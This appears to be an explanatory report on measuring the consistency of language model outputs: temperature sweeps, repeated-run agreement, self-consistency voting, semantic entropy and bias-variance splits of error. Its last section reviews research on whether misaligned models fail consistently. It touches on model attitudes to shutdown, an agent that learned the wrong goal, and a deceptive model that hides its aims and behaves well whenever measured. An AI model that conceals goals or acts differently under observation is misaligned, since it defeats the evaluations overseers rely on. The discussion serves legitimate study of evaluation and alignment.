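
On college mathematics, GPT-4o was right in all ten runs on 44% of the questions and right at least once on 88%. A single run at temperature zero would not have shown that gap. Agreement tended to be lower when the outputs were longer, perhaps because every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Atil and colleagues suspected that the variation came from the techniques services use to run models faster, because a small Llama model gave identical results on their own GPUs without those techniques. Later work on batch size supports this.

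The total agreement rate falls as the number of runs rises. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. Two runs agree about 90% of the time, but five runs all agree only 77% of the time and ten runs 60%. Rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also vary. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 physics answers five times at temperature zero. Between 89% and 93% of the answers received the same mark every time, depending on what reference solution the model was given. Most changes were by one mark, and the larger ones were mostly on questions with several steps.

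The same model was much less steady on essays. It marked 60 scripts, each containing five short essays, six times at temperature zero, and no script received the same total on all six runs. The totals for a given script had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts varied by as much as 15. Three of the runs used one company's servers and three used another's, with average marks about 2 apart. This difference alone would make six identical totals unlikely, so the fact that no script received them overstates how unsteady either service was. But the difference adds a standard deviation of only about one mark, so most of the spread arose within each service.

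The difference in marking scales probably explains part of the contrast. Most of the physics questions were worth one or two marks, so a small change in the model's assessment would often leave the mark unchanged. Each essay was marked out of 20, so a small change could move the mark from 13 to 14, and each script total was the sum of five such marks. An evaluator comparing the stability of two tasks needs to consider how finely each is scored.

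### What happens when the temperature rises

A temperature sweep repeats the same test at several temperatures. Raising the temperature usually makes individual answers vary more, as the formula for the token probabilities implies, but a summary of many answers may hardly change.

The judge in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* scored responses from −10 to +10 for sycophancy, or how much they flattered or deferred to the user. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the variation between repeated scores of the same response from almost nothing to about a point, but barely changed the scores' correlation with the intended order. A minority of the responses accounted for most of the variation. At temperature 0.5, at least half of the 30 responses received the same score all five times.

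The steady correlation is less impressive because the responses were easy to rank. Ten strongly rejected the user's view, ten were neutral and ten were extremely sycophantic. In a larger set made in the same way, the average scores for these groups were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. Random variation of about one point will rarely move a response from one group to another, particularly after averaging five scores. The result shows that this judge can separate flattery from rejection at any of the three temperatures, but ranking responses of similar quality would have been a much harder test.

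Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to the physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Across the three temperatures, the average difference from the human marks, as a share of the marks available, ranged from 0.185 to 0.197 when the model had no answer key and from 0.110 to 0.112 when it had the correct one.

The individual marks were also about as repeatable at the higher temperatures as at zero. Over five runs, 91% to 97% of them were identical at 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 89% to 93% at zero. A lower temperature should make repeated draws more alike, so this small difference in the opposite direction suggests that something other than sampling, such as server conditions, caused much of the remaining variation.

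In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether judges contradict themselves. Each of 650 questions had six candidate answers, making 15 pairs. A judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could choose either answer or call a tie. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the reversal changed the verdict. In one version of the test, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the other they all came from a single model and so were similar in quality.

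| Temperature | Qwen3-4B, varied answers | Qwen3-4B, similar answers | Qwen3-30B, varied answers | Qwen3-30B, similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 37.9% | 16.0% | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 41.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 40.9% |
| 0.7 | 12.9% | 37.8% | 16.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 41.5% |

The share of inconsistent pairs barely changes with the temperature, but it is two and a half to three times as high when the answers are similar. Chance could cause some of this inconsistency, since a judge might change its verdict even when the answers stay in the same order. In a separate check with 800 pairs and 20 verdicts on each, Feng and colleagues estimated that a verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time. If the two judges here are as steady as that, chance accounts for at most about 6 percentage points of the inconsistency,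 and the order of the answers accounts for the rest.

### How to read a flat curve

A flat curve shows that a result is not an artifact of the temperature the evaluator chose. If Feng and colleagues' judges had contradicted themselves only because of random draws, they would have contradicted themselves much less often at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.9. Someone who wants to make these judges more consistent will have to change something other than the temperature.

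But a result can be the same at every temperature and still be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues also gave their model a false answer key, with changes such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large. The error rose to between 0.358 and 0.369, more than three times the error with the correct key, and varied just as little across the three temperatures. Every run used the same false key, so neither more runs nor a different temperature could have exposed the mistake. Temperature also had little effect on the average harshness of the essay judges in Sunkavalli's study.

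A steady average can hide individual marks that go up and down, so it also matters what the curve plots. Yeadon and colleagues' counts of identical marks show that this was not happening in their case. The sycophancy study plotted both the correlation, which stayed flat, and the variability of single scores, which rose about 15-fold. Had it reported only the correlation, readers would have thought that temperature made no difference to this judge.

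A sweep is also weak evidence about tasks, models or temperatures outside it. The physics sweep tested one model on short structured questions. That model's essay marks varied considerably even at temperature zero, so the flat curve for short questions does not imply that its essay marks would be stable.

### Equal temperatures, unequal randomness

Temperature divides a model's raw scores, and different models produce scores on different scales. Giving every model the same temperature, as many studies do to treat them equally, therefore works less well than it seems to.

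Suppose model A gives three possible tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, while model B gives them 4, 2 and 0. Both models rank the tokens in the same order, but at a temperature of 1, two draws from A match 51% of the time and two draws from B match 77% of the time. This difference would disappear if B's temperature were raised to 2, but an evaluator who set both models to 1 might conclude that B is more stable.

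Longer outputs are also more likely to differ between runs. If two runs have a 99% chance of drawing the same token at each uncertain point, they have a 37% chance of still being identical after 100 such points and less than a 1% chance after 500. A model that writes a long chain of thought will therefore produce more varied text than one that answers at once, even if both are equally certain about each token. Many services also sample only from the most probable tokens, and their default cutoffs may differ.

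A fairer comparison matches the models on how much their answers vary. The evaluator chooses a measure of this, such as how often two answers to the same question agree, and then runs each model at several temperatures on practice questions. If model A reaches 80% agreement at a temperature of 0.6 and model B reaches it at 1.1, the evaluator uses those temperatures on the real test. The practice questions need to be separate from the test questions, or the evaluator may pick settings that happen to suit one model on the test.

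The right measure depends on the purpose. Token entropy could suit a comparison of creative writing, and the standard deviation of repeated scores could suit a comparison of judges. Matching models on one measure doesn't guarantee that they match on another, since two models can vary equally in their wording while one changes its conclusions far more often.

Matching models on consistency also removes a difference that some evaluators want to measure. It is useful for finding out which model is more accurate at a given level of consistency. To find out which model will give customers steadier answers, evaluators should run each model at the settings those customers will have. If the budget allows, they can address both questions by running both models at a range of temperatures, plotting accuracy against agreement for each, and comparing the curves.

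Sometimes adjusting the temperature cannot make two models equally consistent across repeated samples. If a model gives its two best tokens exactly the same score, two random draws will agree at most half the time at any temperature above zero. If another model has a single top-scoring token, its rate of agreement approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

Unlike other temperatures, zero means the same thing for every model, which is to pick the most likely token at each step. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges at zero, so they could compare the models on this shared basis. The variation that remains at zero depends on how often a model's top tokens are nearly tied and on how its provider runs the servers.

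### Services that no longer accept a temperature

All of this requires the evaluator to set the temperature, which several leading services no longer allow for reasoning models, the models that write a chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort, which controls how many reasoning tokens it produces before responding, is set to "none". At any higher level, a request that includes a temperature returns an error. The same rule applies to GPT-5.2, and older GPT-5 models reject any request that includes a temperature.

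OpenAI places the same limits on requests for token probabilities. Miller's shortcut for single-token answers requires the probability of the correct token, so evaluators can't use it when reasoning is switched on and have to estimate that probability from repeated runs.

Anthropic has also withdrawn the temperature setting. According to the company's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. In August the company removed the temperature parameter from the message functions of its official Python library. Claude Opus 4.7 already lacked the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models.

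Users cannot always switch off the reasoning either. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, always has its reasoning on, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for Opus 5.5. Companies outside the United States impose limits too. Yeadon and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Reasoner does not accept a temperature.

OpenRouter ignores any temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 and returns an answer as usual, so the evaluator doesn't get an error message showing that the setting had no effect. An evaluator could sweep from 0 to 1 and get a flat curve only because every request ran at the same hidden setting. Evaluators can guard against this by checking that answers to a few open-ended prompts become more varied as the temperature goes up. If they don't, the sweep may not have changed the temperature at all.

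### What evaluators can still compare

Repeated sampling still works on these services because the evaluator doesn't need to know the temperature to estimate run variance and item variance. The formulas assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The results describe the service as customers receive it, which is often what an evaluator wants to know.

Such results can't show why one service is steadier than another. If one model repeats its answer 90% of the time and another 70%, the first may have more concentrated probabilities, or its provider may have chosen a lower temperature, and an outside observer can't tell which.

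An evaluator who used to lower the temperature to reduce noise can average more runs instead. Averaging five runs cuts the run variance of a score to a fifth, whatever the provider's temperature setting. But the average estimates how well the model does across all the answers it might give, whereas a run at temperature zero tests only one of them, which may be better or worse than the rest.

Reasoning effort, which evaluators can still change, affects how much work the model does before it answers, so comparing effort levels doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking without an answer key, its average error fell from 0.185 to 0.108. The same error had moved by only 0.012 across the whole temperature sweep. If a model becomes more stable at a higher effort, the evaluator can't tell whether its draws became less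 random or its reasoning improved. Comparing effort levels is still useful for choosing one.

Temperature sweeps are still possible on GPT-5.4 with the reasoning effort set to "none", but the results may not carry over to the reasoning modes that people use for harder problems.

Evaluators have the most control over models they can download. They can choose any temperature, read the token probabilities and use batch-invariant software to remove the effect of other traffic. Repeating a prompt with and without random draws then shows how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the arithmetic. For a matched comparison with a closed service, evaluators can measure how often the service repeats its answers, then adjust the downloaded model's temperature until it repeats its own equally often.

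## Agreement among a model's own answers as a sign of correctness

Most people who use language models have no answer key to check answers against. A simple substitute is to ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If nine of ten samples agree, the answer gets a confidence of 90%. This estimate is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers with that confidence are correct.

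### Voting over sampled answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the simplest version in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes several chains of thought for one question, and a program keeps the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% using greedy decoding. Weighting the samples by the probability the model assigned them made almost no difference (74.1%). Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy, and that later systems reused the winning answer's share of the samples as a confidence score.

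Wang and colleagues expected different routes of correct reasoning to reach the same answer and mistakes to lead to different ones. If so, the most common answer can be right even when most samples are wrong. Suppose 40% of samples give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong ones. The right answer is then the most common, with 40% of samples against 10% for each wrong answer. But if the 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common, and drawing more samples makes this result more certain.

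*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines such losses on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. It found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another, according to Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Many of these losses may be small, since a question that the model gets right in 5% of samples counts as a loss when voting reduces that rate to zero.

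Voting also helps less when single answers are already good. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and drew five samples for each. For the six larger models, the majority answer was 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the first sample. These figures may overstate the benefit. GPT-5 gained the most, from 97.3% to 99.0%, but it scored 98.6% to 98.8% in other single runs on the same questions, so its first sample was probably unlucky. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that gains on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse when many samples are drawn.

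### Checking a long text sentence by sentence

Voting needs short answers that a program can match. A biography makes dozens of claims, and no two samples will have the same wording. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore checked each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write a main text and then 20 more samples from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. A language model judged whether each sample supported each sentence in the main text, and the sentence's score was the fraction of samples that did not. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples failed to support would score 0.75, which suggests that GPT-3 made it up.

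They also tried four other ways to compare the texts, including one that measures similarity of wording and one that looks for contradictions. In their test on 238 passages about people and other Wikipedia subjects, the approach found false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. But false sentences were common in the test, where human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking an average passage of eight sentences required generating 20 extra texts and making 160 comparisons.

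An alternative that takes less computation is to have the model state its confidence in each claim as it writes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 claims from biographies. Stated confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims the evidence contradicted.

### Grouping answers by meaning

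Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied it to detecting invented facts in *Nature* in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect such inventions, sets out the steps. A program draws K samples and tests every pair with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The share p_k of each group is its number of answers divided by K, and the entropy is

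H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose that of ten samples, seven mean A, two mean B and one means C. A wins the vote with 70%. The three groups contribute 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332 bits, so the entropy is about 1.16 bits. The maximum, reached when all ten samples differ in meaning, is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Dividing by this maximum, as *HalluScan* does, gives about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

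These figures depend on the grouping being right. The table shows what happens to the same ten answers when the program makes a mistake.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Winning answer and share | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7, 2, 1 | A, 70% | 1.16 |
| Two wordings of A kept apart | 4, 3, 2, 1 | A, 40% | 1.85 |
| B merged with A | 9, 1 | A, 90% | 0.47 |
| Every wording of A kept apart | 2, and eight groups of 1 | B, 20% | 3.12 |

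Splitting paraphrases makes the model look less certain than it is, and in the last row it makes B the winning answer. Merging different answers hides disagreement. Both mistakes are plausible. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, most answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and a few gave it as New York City. Being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse, so a strict test would treat these two correct answers as different.

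Researchers also group answers in other ways. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75, a threshold chosen with the help of native speakers. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers, so its entropies are not comparable with those from the method above. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) lists newer variants, such as kernel entropy and nearest-neighbor entropy, that use degrees of similarity instead of assigning each answer to a single group.

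Semantic entropy also means little without the sampling temperature. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of a very small Qwen model that chose option D with a token entropy of zero, which would normally mean complete certainty. Yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five samples drawn from the same probabilities as the first answer would almost certainly all have been D, so these probably came from a more random setting.

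### Does agreement indicate knowledge?

All three methods rely on the argument that a model will repeat its answer if training has given it a strong tendency to produce the right one, and will give scattered answers if it is guessing. Agreement would therefore indicate that the model has this tendency.

The second premise fails when a model has learned a common misconception, because the model doesn't know the correct answer but its answers still don't scatter. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested three models on 993 questions about Scrum, a framework for organizing software teams, with five runs per question. One question asked whether the "product owner" is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. All three models chose "true", as many practitioners would, but under the official guide,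 the whole team has this responsibility. Telling the models to base their answers on the guide did not help.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The average was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, a gap too small to separate them reliably. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a replacement for semantic entropy, explains that entropy compares an answer only with the other answers the model might produce, so it cannot show that they are all wrong.

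The first premise fails when a question has several good answers. A model asked to name a city in Italy might name ten different cities in ten samples. Every answer would be right, but the top vote share would be 10% and the entropy would be at its maximum. Grouping by meaning doesn't help, because Rome and Milan are different answers.

However, models can agree even when a question has several good answers. Another Scrum question asked where a team records its most important improvements. The official key gave one list of tasks, but all three models chose another, which the guide also allows. Vilar and colleagues considered the models' answer defensible and the question ambiguous. The models' agreement didn't show that there was a second good answer.

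Even when the premises usually hold, the chance that a unanimous answer is right depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to questions whose answers it knows, and gives the same wrong answer every time to 30% of the others. On an easy test where it knows 60% of the answers, it will be unanimous and right on 60% of questions and unanimous and wrong on 12%, so 83% of its unanimous answers are right. On a hard test where it knows 20%, the same behavior makes it unanimous and right on 20% of questions and unanimous and wrong on 24%, so only 45% of its unanimous answers are right.

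### How often high agreement goes with a wrong answer

Recent measurements differ about as much as this example suggests. On Ku's law school questions, the six larger models gave the same answer in all five samples 89% to 95% of the time. At most about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous answers were wrong, and at most 6% of those from QwQ-32B, the weakest of the six. These upper limits assume that each model was unanimous on every question its majority vote got wrong.

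Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1 mini did better when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, with an error rate of 28% at the same level of agreement.

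The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions and again found that GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller model but was no more accurate. In a smaller check on newer models, with ten samples for each of the 48 questions, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the test. Ding notes that a minority of the questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and on those a good model would consistently give an answer that is marked wrong.

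Larger models do not necessarily make fewer self-consistent errors, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines as wrong answers whose meaning stays the same in the greedy answer and 15 further samples. In two families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors was therefore undetectable by resampling.

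Tan and colleagues also found that semantic entropy detects these errors no better than chance, which is nearly true by definition because they selected errors on which the samples agreed. The trend with size is more informative, although the models are now old and the questions tested general and scientific knowledge.

### How well agreement ranks answers

A confidence score can be poorly calibrated and still help readers decide which answers to check first. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

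Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other. Confidence that the models stated along with their answers did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937. Unanimous errors explain much of the difference. For one model, all three extra samples agreed with four of its nine wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with those, which limits the AUROC of agreement to 0.78 for that model. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that neither agreement nor stated confidence was clearly better.

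Althoubi tested agreement on a larger scale, with eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. For two sizes of Qwen3, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on mathematics problems and between 0.81 and 0.89 across four other tests. Agreement was therefore a fairly good guide to which answers to check first, at least for these models.

Lucky guesses limit how well any such score can perform on multiple-choice tests. If a model has accuracy a and a random guess is right with probability c, the model answers a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions correctly without guessing, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. The best possible score would rank all of these answers above every wrong one, but it could not distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so it would rank a lucky guess above an unlucky one only half the time. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly, with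 a chance rate of 25%. The formula implies that it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing and that 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The best possible AUROC is then 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 0.735. The measured AUROC of 0.605 is less poor relative to that limit than relative to 1.

Turning on Qwen3's reasoning made its answers more accurate but made agreement among them a slightly worse sign of correctness. To see why, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. The chance was higher with reasoning on for both model sizes on all five tests. On the mathematics set, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The difference remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least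 twice in both modes, so it wasn't only because the problems left unsolved with reasoning on were harder.

More agreement among wrong answers should make voting less effective, but reasoning also left fewer problems for voting to fix. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi then tried seven ways of giving more weight to samples that appeared more confident, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations significantly outperformed an ordinary majority vote, and the two methods chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

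Agreement can also save money, even if it doesn't identify which answers are right. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus appeared. This took an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.

### Being right on every run

Because a steady average can hide changing results, some evaluators also report the share of questions that a model gets right on every run. If p_i is again the model's chance of answering question i correctly, the expected share over R runs is the average of p_i^R. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly is expected to get 73% of the questions right on all of three runs and 35% on all of ten. A model that is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same average accuracy, but its share stays at 90% however many runs there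 are.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested eight models on 100 short puzzles meant to be easy for people, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another language model marked the answers. On average, the share of puzzles a model answered correctly on every run was 10.3 percentage points below its accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right on every run | Gap in points |
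|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% | 12.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking have nearly the same accuracy, but someone who needs a right answer every time would do better with GPT-5.4. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model implies only three. The number of runs matters here, as it does for total agreement rates, and ten runs would probably have produced wider gaps.

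The gap also understates how many questions had mixed results. Haiku answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly on all three runs, which accounts for 174 of its 223 right answers. The other 49 came from questions it got right only once or twice, so at least 25 questions were right on some runs and wrong on others. The model that marked the answers may have caused some of these changes.

The repetition trials by Pinhanez and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so marking was not a problem. In the table, "consistently" again means on at least nine of ten runs.

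| Model and temperature | Average accuracy | Consistently right | Consistently right or wrong | Share of consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.3 | 64.5% | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.0 | 61.6% | 43% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 0.3 | 80.5% | 80% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1.0 | 80.5% | 78% | 94% | 83% |

As the temperature rose, the gap between how often the small model was right and how often it was consistently right grew from about 6 points to 19. The larger model had almost no gap at either temperature. It was more dependable, but its consistency was less informative because it was consistent on nearly every question, so its consistent answers were right about as often as its answers in general.

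The small model's consistent answers were more often right at the higher temperature (86%) than at the lower one (73%). Fewer answers counted as consistent at the higher temperature, because more randomness breaks up weak preferences. Most models did not show the same pattern on a harder set of medical questions, where consistent answers were often no more accurate at high temperatures and sometimes less accurate. Before relying on agreement, a user therefore needs to check how often agreed answers are right on questions of similar difficulty with known answers, using the same settings.

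## Consistent answers that are consistently wrong

Repetition can reduce only the part of a model's error that changes from run to run. A standard statistical formula separates that part from the mistakes the model repeats every time.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Take again the judge that gave an essay 70 on eleven runs, 65 on six and 75 on three, and suppose the correct grade is 60. The average grade is 69.25, so the judge's bias on this essay is 9.25 points. The variance is the average squared distance between the single grades and their own average. Together, the squared bias and the variance make up the average squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct grade:

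average squared error = bias² + variance

96.25 = 85.56 + 10.69

These averages are over samples from one fixed model. Machine-learning textbooks usually apply the same formula to differences between models trained on different data, so their bias and variance figures measure something else.

If the judge graded the essay 20 more times and the evaluator averaged the grades, the variance would fall to 0.53 but the squared bias would stay at 85.56, so the error would fall by only about a tenth.

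The formula also works for questions that a model gets right (1) or wrong (0). If the model is right with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is the run variance, p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the error rate. The table compares two models on ten questions. The steady model is always right on six and always wrong on four, while the erratic model has a 60% chance of being right on each run of each question.

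| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Squared bias | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over 101 runs | 60% | 98% |

An evaluator who repeated the test without an answer key would soon see that the erratic model was unreliable, because its answers would keep changing. The steady model would look perfect after any number of runs. Item variance doesn't matter here because the formula compares each answer with the correct answer to its own question.

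### Do capable models fail consistently?

Researchers in AI safety worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A capable system with a wrong goal would presumably fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in this way or are a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

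error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 for the steady model, 0.6 for the erratic one and 0.11 for the essay judge.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all strong models in mid-2025 but well behind today's best. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, the broad knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. They also asked the models about their attitudes to matters such as being switched off. Finally, they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

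For the existing models, they collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten versions of the prompt with different worked examples, with three runs of each version, so the variance on those tests includes the effects of both changing the examples and repeated sampling. On the other tasks, they repeated the same prompt. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every sample.

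Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, on every task and for every model. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

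Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and found that two wrong answers match more often when a model's reasoning is switched on. Hägele and colleagues compared long and short runs in the same mode, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Althoubi's. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning, which is closer to Althoubi's comparison, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

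The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on the MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, but more incoherent on the questions that needed the most. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Among the small models that imitated the search program, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so the larger ones were more incoherent.

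Hägele and colleagues also confirmed that averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce bias. When they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, only the variance fell, in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Agents often can't use this method because their actions can't be repeated and averaged.

### A rising share of a shrinking error

Error-incoherence measures the proportion of error that comes from variance, regardless of the error's total size. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.25. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03 has an error-incoherence of 0.60, although its variance is less than a third of the small model's. Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both normally fall as models grow, and that they chose a ratio to separate the type of error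 from its frequency.

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but it hardly ever makes a mistake, so a high error-incoherence does not guarantee that a model would fail to pursue a harmful goal competently. A member of the paper's team replied that this would still be a better position, because the remaining failures would not be directed at one goal across runs.

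On a single pass-or-fail test, the ratio is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the pass rate. A model that passes a software test on 10% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.1 on that test, and one that passes on 90% of runs has 0.9. Any improvement short of a 100% pass rate therefore makes the errors look more incoherent. The SWE-bench analysis scores each automatic test this way, which makes it hard to compare models of different ability.

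But the property doesn't account for the result about length. Harder tasks have lower pass rates, which should push the ratio down, yet it went up. When two groups of runs have the same average pass rate, a higher ratio can only come from more variation between runs. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions scored nearly the same as runs with fewer, but had much higher error-incoherence.

### Bias depends on the target

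Bias is distance from a target, so measuring it requires choosing a target first. The discussion under RobertM's post mentions an AI agent that learned to play a video game in which it was supposed to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it. For the same behavior, the agent makes no errors if the target is reaching the end of the level, but makes the same error nearly every time if the target is collecting the coin.

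Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Their tasks had clear answer keys, and they assumed the gap between reward and intention was negligible, so their experiments provide little evidence about a model that faithfully pursues a badly chosen training goal. They see this as a reason to give such goals relatively more attention.

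Variation is not always a mistake, either. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves, and an evaluator who compared each move with a single "correct" one would count this as error. Judging the player by their results over many games would be fairer.

Hidden goals are a harder problem. RobertM argued that a model deliberately concealing its aims could look friendly during testing, whatever kinds of errors it still made. The paper's team replied that a deceptive model consistently produces an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its hidden aim. If it behaves well whenever someone is measuring, the measured bias will be small.

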